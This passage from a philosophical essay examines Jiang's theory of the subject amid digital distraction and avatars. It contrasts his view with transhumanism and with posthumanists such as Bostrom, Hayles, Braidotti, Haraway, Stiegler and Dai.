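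Limited attention is different from mortality, since an immortal being with one pair of eyes could also be distracted. The connection with death comes from other parts of Jiang's work, such as his turn to the intensity of death in the AI essay. In the 2024 newspaper interview, he also called life a process from birth to death that each person has to face alone.

Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, makes the stronger claim outright in an article on uploading minds to computers. Wang argues that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system, so copying the brain's organisation does not transfer it. The upload's survival is pointless if it is not conscious, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". Wang concludes that mortality is the basis of consciousness, not a defect in it. Jiang could accept this, but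 his own argument concerns how a subject appears in a body that fails or wanders, and would hold even if Wang were wrong about the physics.

### From the mask to the avatar

Two years before the body essay, Jiang examined the social side of the double in "Persona as Medium". Jiang traces the persona from the Greek mask, through the person of modern philosophy and the author in modern literature, to the avatar. Feeling gradually becomes central to the persona in this history. The latest personas include *renshe* (人设), the characters that celebrities and ordinary users construct for their audiences.

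Jiang draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life as a performance. In face-to-face conversation, people must control their expressions from second to second. Online they have more time, and someone can spend a minute choosing a sticker of a laughing face without laughing.

Jiang calls this culture of performed feeling *qinggan zhuyi* (情感主义), which is also the usual Chinese translation of "emotivism", the view that moral judgements express the speaker's feelings. If "that was cruel" only expresses a feeling, a convincing performance of outrage counts for as much as a reason. Alasdair MacIntyre is a likely influence on Jiang, since *After Virtue* (1981) blames emotivism for the state of modern morality and discusses Goffman as part of that argument.

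Jiang arranges his three remedies by direction. Neuroscience goes down to the brain processes beneath the performance. Philosophical therapy goes up to reflection, as when a Stoic examines the judgement behind her anger. Small-scale affects, such as the tension someone feels on entering a room after a quarrel, move sideways between people. None of the three is obviously sufficient. A brain scan cannot show whether anger is fair, Stoic reflection requires a good deal of self-command to begin with, and affects spread through mobs as easily as among friends.

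The fourth path, friendship and "negative community", returns to finitude. Jiang associates it with thinkers since Jacques Derrida, who wrote in *Politics of Friendship* (1994) that friendship includes, from the start, the knowledge that one friend will die before the other. An avatar can outlast its owner, and a social network may go on announcing a dead man's birthday, but only the people who receive the announcement can miss him. It is less clear how a negative community would form among people who know one another mostly through avatars.

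### Can distraction help the subject?

Distraction is an odd resource for a subject under threat, because companies make money from it. Pritchard, writing for a research centre in Milwaukee, describes an economy that exploits attention that digital interruptions have already broken up. Pang Yonghong and Zhong Jia report in an article on digital minimalism that Chinese internet users spent an average of 28.7 hours a week online in 2024, and that over 30,000 people had joined a group on the website Douban against dependence on technology.

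Video games belong to the same economy. *Paidia的消逝* (2024) ("The Disappearance of Paidia") borrows the sociologist Roger Caillois's term "paidia", meaning free, spontaneous play. It argues that commercial video games promise such play but set up a field of control in which desires multiply and turn into revenue. This applies to nightmare games too, since people have to buy them.

There is nevertheless an older case for distraction. Shan Xiaoxi, a Marxist media theorist, lists both distraction and shock among the new aesthetic forms that electronic media produced. In "Cult of Distraction" (1926), Siegfried Kracauer wrote that the rapid fragments of entertainment in Berlin's picture palaces let an audience of office workers see the disorder of their own lives. He objected when the theatres reassembled the fragments into a solemn whole. Walter Benjamin added in the 1930s that people get to know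 buildings in a state of distraction, by living in them, and that habits formed this way help them cope with new tasks. The habits Benjamin describes are close to a body schema, and Kracauer's fragments are close to Jiang's gap.

Someone scrolling through a feed of short videos may give each clip her full attention for fifteen seconds, and autoplay starts the next before she can look away or decide to continue. The platform profits by leaving few moments in which her mind might wander, so the distraction it provides is nearly the opposite of the kind Jiang's argument requires. That kind is more likely when the connection drops, or when she notices the phone in her hand and cannot remember why she picked it up.

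Experiments give this mixed support. In 2012 Benjamin Baird and colleagues asked people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, gave most of them a break, and then set some of the same problems again. Those who did an easy task during the break, which let their minds wander, improved more than those who rested or did a demanding task. Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane found no such benefit from mind-wandering in 2016. Claims of general damage were not well established either. Thain (2022), in *Not all digital distractions are negative*, pointed out that the long-term studies needed to show that attention spans were shrinking did not exist.

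A lapse in attention can usefully reveal a person's vulnerability and still do harm, as when a delivery rider glances at an app in traffic and hits a van. That risk is a good reason to protect attention, as the Friends of Attention coalition wants to do in e-flux's *Machinic Attention and Its Adversaries* (2026). Tuo Jianqing of Xi'an Jiaotong University is more conciliatory and proposes "harmonic coexistence" between people and digital media, according to the university's *XJTU professor unveils strategy to solve digital media dilemmas* (2026).

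Jiang's proposal has an advantage over digital minimalism because a lapse doesn't require self-control. A minimalist who deletes her apps must already be able to govern herself, and the feed wears down that ability. In the interview, Jiang says that solitude usually begins passively, when the world pushes someone out, and can become active once that person starts to ask what their life is for. Distraction might also begin passively and become active, although he does not draw the parallel.

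But somebody has to notice the lapse and do something with it. In "Vanishing Images", Jiang objected that Virilio and Baudrillard had no answer to the disappearance of the subject, and the same objection may apply to his own proposal. He could reply that noticing sometimes just happens to people, as when the falling avatar startles the player out of the game. That would explain how she notices the lapse, but she still has to decide whether to restart the game.

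## Where Jiang parts from transhumanists and from Western posthumanists

Jiang's most direct complaint is that posthumanists treat the subject as out of date. *Untouchable Trauma* (Jiang, 2019) links this complaint to posthumanism's "disconnection thesis", a phrase that almost certainly comes from the philosopher David Roden. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden groups people with their tools, cities and domestic animals in one system, the "Wide Human". A being becomes posthuman when some technical change makes it independent of that system. A woman with a memory implant would still belong to the system, however strange her mind became, but a program that people wrote to run a factory would leave it if the program later ran the factory for its own purposes.

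Roden doubts that phenomenology, to which Jiang wants to return, can account for such a break. He argues that part of experience is "dark", meaning that people have it without understanding its nature. For example, someone can tell two very similar reds apart when they are side by side, but if she sees only one of them a minute later, she cannot say which it is. If people know their own experience this poorly, they can hardly use it to determine what every possible mind must be like. The objection is weaker against Jiang than against most phenomenologists, because the subject he wants to rebuild does not fully understand or control itself.

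Jiang describes that subject at length in *相信此世*, his essay on Deleuze and Kierkegaard. He does not mention the transhumanist Nick Bostrom there, nor Donna Haraway, Hayles, Braidotti or the French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler. How he would answer them has to be inferred from his essays.

### Is death a defect?

Bostrom made his case against death in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon, which stands for ageing, eats thousands of people every day, and nobody can fight it. The kingdom builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and its wise men say that being eaten gives life meaning. When engineers kill the dragon with a missile, the king regrets that they did not start sooner. Bostrom thinks that people who cannot avoid a harm find reasons to value it, and that these reasons lead to needless deaths once the harm can be avoided.

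This argument does not depend on moving minds into computers. In a 2008 paper, Bostrom called a being posthuman if its healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeded anything a present human could reach without new technology. A healthy woman of 200 would qualify, even with the brain she was born with. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Digital Immortality Why It Is Possible Why It Is Necessary*, goes much further. It argues that because a brain already supports a conscious person, physics permits structures that do this, and it doesn't matter whether they are made of carbon or silicon. But a working brain shows only that brains can support a conscious person. It doesn't show that the material is irrelevant, which opponents of uploading deny.

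Hayles is one of them. She begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with a scene by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a robot surgeon reads and destroys a patient's brain layer by layer, and the patient wakes up inside a computer. Hayles wondered how anyone could think a mind would come through this unchanged. Part of her answer goes back to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 measured the information in a message by its probability *p*, as −log₂ *p*. Engineers needed a measure that ignored meaning. By this measure, a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever the toss decides. Hayles objects that others went on to treat information as if it could exist without a body.

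A transhumanist could offer to simulate the body too, but the simulation would probably have to include bodily desires, since even the wish to leave the ordinary body behind can come from one. In *Morphological Fantasies* (2022), a study of the Chinese artist Tian Xiaolei's videos, Xiaoli Yang finds an unrestrainable lust for fusing with technology in *The Creation* (2015).

Hayles hoped for a posthuman who would use information technology and still celebrate finitude. Jiang probably agrees with her about finitude, though his tone is not celebratory. He takes from Kierkegaard's *The Sickness unto Death* the idea of a self that is always dying but never dies. Such a self despairs of being itself, and in the lowest form of this despair it wishes to be someone else. If Kierkegaard is right, a person could cure every illness, live for a thousand years and improve herself again and again, and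 still be in despair.

*An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology* (Wei and Ma, 2026) describes how this might happen. The user of enhancement technology imagines a perfect "original self" and measures her actual self against it. Each upgrade produces a new actual self, which sees what the last one lacked and is soon dissatisfied too. Wei and Ma conclude that enhancement has so far left the individual's finitude unchanged. Their account fits people who buy a new phone every year quite well, but not a man who takes a drug for dementia because he wants to go on recognising his daughter.

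Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" in 2006 that is a stronger challenge to Jiang. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad should consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think that lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is best. Hardly anyone thinks that people would be better subjects if they died at 40, so Jiang would need to explain why dying at 80 is better than dying at 200.

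Jiang could answer that mortality matters rather than lifespan, since a healthy woman of 200 could still die in an accident tomorrow. This is a good answer, but it concedes nearly everything Bostrom asks for in practice, because Jiang would have no reason to oppose treatments for ageing. He would disagree only with those who promise that nobody need ever die.

### Affirmation and despair

Jiang is further from Braidotti on affirmation than from anyone else in the debate, although both start from Deleuze. In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, Braidotti (2020) connects interest in the posthuman with fast-moving technology, but also with the limits of economic globalisation and the "war on terror". Her subject is "nomadic", meaning it keeps changing through its relations with other people, animals and machines. The abstract of the Chinese version, *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2023), lists embodiment,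 relations and affirmation among its features. It also describes Braidotti's view of the world as monistic and centred on *zoe*, her word for the life humans share with all other living things.

If a factory poisons a river and the people who live along it fall ill, they share an injury. Braidotti would say that they become a "we" only by doing something together, such as testing the water and bringing the fish back. She judges a way of living by whether it expands what people can do and the ways they can relate to others.

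Jiang's criticism of the philosopher Ada Jaarsma suggests how he would respond. In *Kierkegaard After the Genome* (2017), Jaarsma describes the Kierkegaardian self as a "relational becoming" that is multiple, distributed and dynamic, words Braidotti could also have used. Jiang objects that Jaarsma almost completely misses the negative mood of *The Sickness unto Death*. He considers the reply that the death of an old self and the birth of a new one are two sides of the same event, but answers that it matters which side a philosopher puts first. A subject centred on birth strives to keep going, as everything does in Spinoza, while one centred on death finds that everything in it came from outside and that it has no inner source of strength to begin again.

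He therefore argues that growth in vitality is not enough to judge how someone lives. He writes that one must also look at the absolute break between the self and itself, and between the self and the world.

Braidotti had already criticised this kind of ethics in "Affirmation versus Vulnerability" (2006). She does not deny pain, but in her view an experience is negative because it stops people from acting and relating to others, and ethics is the slow work of restoring their ability to do so. An ethics built on vulnerability risks leaving the people by the river as permanent victims.

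Some of what Jiang writes supports her. He criticizes most of the negation in Deleuze as only a temporary step toward new creation. Yet he also writes that the powerlessness of thought offers the strongest opportunity for making a new self, and he ends with a subject who passes through absolute negation and then stands in the world. That negation also looks like a step toward something. The remaining difference is about how people should respond to suffering that leads nowhere. Jiang's philosophy has room for a father whose child has died and who never turns his grief into a project.

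### The subject and the network

In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), Haraway made the classic case for a self without firm borders. She argued that science and technology had already blurred the lines between human and animal, organism and machine, and the physical and the non-physical. The cyborg was her image for people who had stopped longing for an original wholeness. She was more concerned with politics than with implants. She argued that women who assembled chips in Asia and women who typed in American offices shared no common nature, but could form alliances by choice, which she called affinity.

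Haraway has since declined the name "posthumanist" and prefers to speak of living with companion species. Her argument still helps anyone who depends on devices. A player who steers an avatar with a controller in her mouth is a full member of the world Haraway describes, because nobody in it is pure or self-sufficient.

In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles also extends thinking beyond the person. She defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. By this definition, plants and computers can have cognition without being conscious, and they combine with people in "cognitive assemblages". One of her examples is Los Angeles's traffic control system, in which sensors, software, engineers and drivers together determine when cars move.

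Jiang also uses the word "unthought" (非思) in *Fragmentation or Distraction* (2026), where he associates it with a negative dimension of the body. It is unclear whether he has Hayles in mind, since Foucault used the term too. Hayles's unthought works smoothly most of the time, whereas Jiang looks for a subject in lapses and interruptions.

But he does not want to rebuild a sealed, self-governing individual. He explains that in *The Fold*, Deleuze's book on Leibniz, a subject comes into being where many forces gather and form a point of view. This point is itself a field in which forces collect and scatter. Haraway and Hayles could accept most of this account.

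They would find his account of what unites people less familiar. Near the end of *相信此世*, Jiang turns to irony and humour. The ironist steps back from everything and finds it empty, while the more modest humorist starts from the same vulnerability but reaches out to other people through it. Jiang quotes the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thinks an ironist's solidarity rests on a sense of shared danger and doesn't require a shared human nature. Jiang leaves the question of how vulnerability leads to empathy for later research.

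Suppose a faulty sensor in the traffic system turns a light green and a car kills a cyclist. Jiang could say that the driver and the engineer who ignored a warning can be sorry in a way an assemblage cannot, because each knows what it is to be vulnerable. Hayles could reasonably reply that without a description of the whole assemblage, everyone would blame the driver and the sensor would stay broken. Courts and inquiries need her kind of account to find out who should answer for the death. They also need Jiang's kind to explain why an answer matters to the cyclist's family.

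### Tools that make their makers

Stiegler (1952–2020) argued that humans exist only through technics, his word for tools and techniques taken together. This goes further than the claim that people depend on technology. In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), he retold the Greek myth of Epimetheus, who gave claws, fur and speed to the animals and had nothing left for humans. His brother Prometheus stole fire and the arts to make up for it. In Stiegler's reading, humans therefore lack the kind of nature other animals have, and have technics in its place.

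He supported this with the archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan's work on early humans, whose brains and stone tools developed together over a very long time. A chipped flint also preserves its maker's gestures, so a child can learn from someone long dead. Stiegler thought this kind of memory, kept outside the body and the genes, made humans human. The memory implant would be a late addition to a series of memory-preserving tools that began with flint.

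This seems to leave no room for Jiang's gap between humans and technology, because if there was never a human being before tools, it is unclear what is on the human side. Jiang can answer that Merleau-Ponty's gap between touching and being touched is within a single body and does not need two separate things. Stiegler could agree, since his human being has a lack at its centre from the start.

Jiang and Stiegler would still disagree about what to do. Stiegler called technics a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for both poison and cure, and he looked for the cure in better technics. His research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris developed Lignes de temps, a program that lets viewers cut a film into segments and annotate them. A Stieglerian would tell Jiang that someone who never learned to reflect learns nothing from a lapse of attention, and that people learn to reflect with the help of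 books, schools and perhaps such software. Jiang needs to explain how someone comes to notice a lapse and use it, and this is the best available answer.

His remarks on cinema suggest why he might hesitate. Deleuze thought that film could shock viewers into thinking. Jiang warns that the same shock can control them, and wonders whether Sergei Eisenstein, who wanted his films to make the masses see society as a whole, was also stifling each viewer's own thoughts. The designer of an educational program takes the same risk. This fits Stiegler's idea of the *pharmakon*, a cure that can also become a poison.

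Wei and Ma cite Stiegler for the view that technology alters human abilities without raising their total, and they apply it to imagination. Someone curious about a distant city can look at it online from every side, and no longer has to picture the parts she cannot see. The example is plausible, though they do not measure anyone's imagination before and after search engines. Images can also prompt imagination, as when a child sees a photograph of Samarkand and invents a story about it.

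### Dai and the subject that cannot disappear

Jiang's colleague Dai Yuchen takes the negative subject from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and Lacan's follower Slavoj Žižek. In *Technological Singularity and Its Limitations* (2024), Dai calls this subject the "solid kernel" of what people will still be after they fall into the singularity.

Lacan's theory explains why a kernel might be both negative and solid. People become subjects by entering language, which gives them names and descriptions that never quite fit. For Lacan, the subject is this failure to fit and not a trait like height or impatience, so the memory implant could record all its owner's traits without recording the subject. A superintelligence also could not remove this lack by supplying more information, which is presumably why Dai is confident.

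Jiang is close to this position but has doubts about Žižek. In the Deleuze essay he rejects Žižek's reading of Deleuze because it confuses "subtraction" with extinction. Jiang says that extinction begins and ends in a void, whereas Deleuze cuts things away to get back to an abundance of life. He admits that the mistake is instructive, because the void Žižek found in Deleuze resembles the abyss that Jiang finds in Kierkegaard.

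A more important difference is that Dai thinks the subject survives the singularity, while Jiang thinks it is already disappearing and needs rebuilding. Dai's view is more comforting but harder to use as criticism. If everyone has the same indestructible kernel, it is hard to say what a woman who spends all day scrolling on her phone has lost. Jiang can say what she has lost, but he can't guarantee that anyone will get it back.

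Language models raise another problem for Dai, since they too work with words that never quite fit. A Lacanian would probably reply that a model has never been an infant, who needs milk and comfort, has to ask others for them, and wants something more than it receives. If that is right, a helpless body matters as much to the subject as language does, and Dai's and Jiang's views are closer than their sources suggest.

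### Has the posthuman era begun?

Wei and Ma think much of this discussion is premature. They accept "posthuman" as a way of thinking about how people and technology develop together, and credit it to Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti. They object to the term "posthuman era" because it would mean that the change was complete and human life had a new form.

Some of their examples from daily life have held up better than others. The Rabbit R1, a pocket AI assistant that went on sale in 2024, did little that a smartphone could not. The AI agents of 2026 weaken this example because they carry out long tasks on their own. The driverless taxis in Beijing and Wuhan, which taxi drivers boycotted during trials, better illustrate how slowly habits and laws adapt to a machine that already works.

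Wei and Ma also give philosophical reasons. They regard virtual space as a place where people can think but cannot live. They add that AI systems do not decide for themselves and so cannot be subjects on equal terms with people. Chatbots that imitate the dead, for instance, sound mechanical as soon as a conversation calls for a white lie, and nobody can touch them. A better model may learn to tell the white lie, but it still could not hug a widow, so this part of the argument holds at least until someone builds a convincing body.

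Jiang thinks ordinary digital images already threaten the subject, so he does not need to settle whether the era has begun. He disagrees more sharply with Wei and Ma about what people should hold on to. Both sides refer to Kierkegaard's *On the Concept of Irony*. Wei and Ma find in it a warning that ironists often turn into nothing, as they fear enhanced people will. Jiang takes from it the idea that a subject becomes free as it steps back from everything.

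Their remedies differ accordingly. Wei and Ma recommend two nostalgic styles, Frutiger Aero and vaporwave. Frutiger Aero is the glossy look of 2000s computer interfaces, with bubbles and tropical fish, and vaporwave distorts old music and images. Wei and Ma think these styles can slow people down, revive their imagination and console them a little, like a visit home. Vaporwave's distorted samples resemble the decaying films in an example Jiang took from Laura Marks, but he values such images for the break they open, not for consolation. People can also enjoy both styles without slowing down, and Wei and Ma concede that the styles are consumer goods too.
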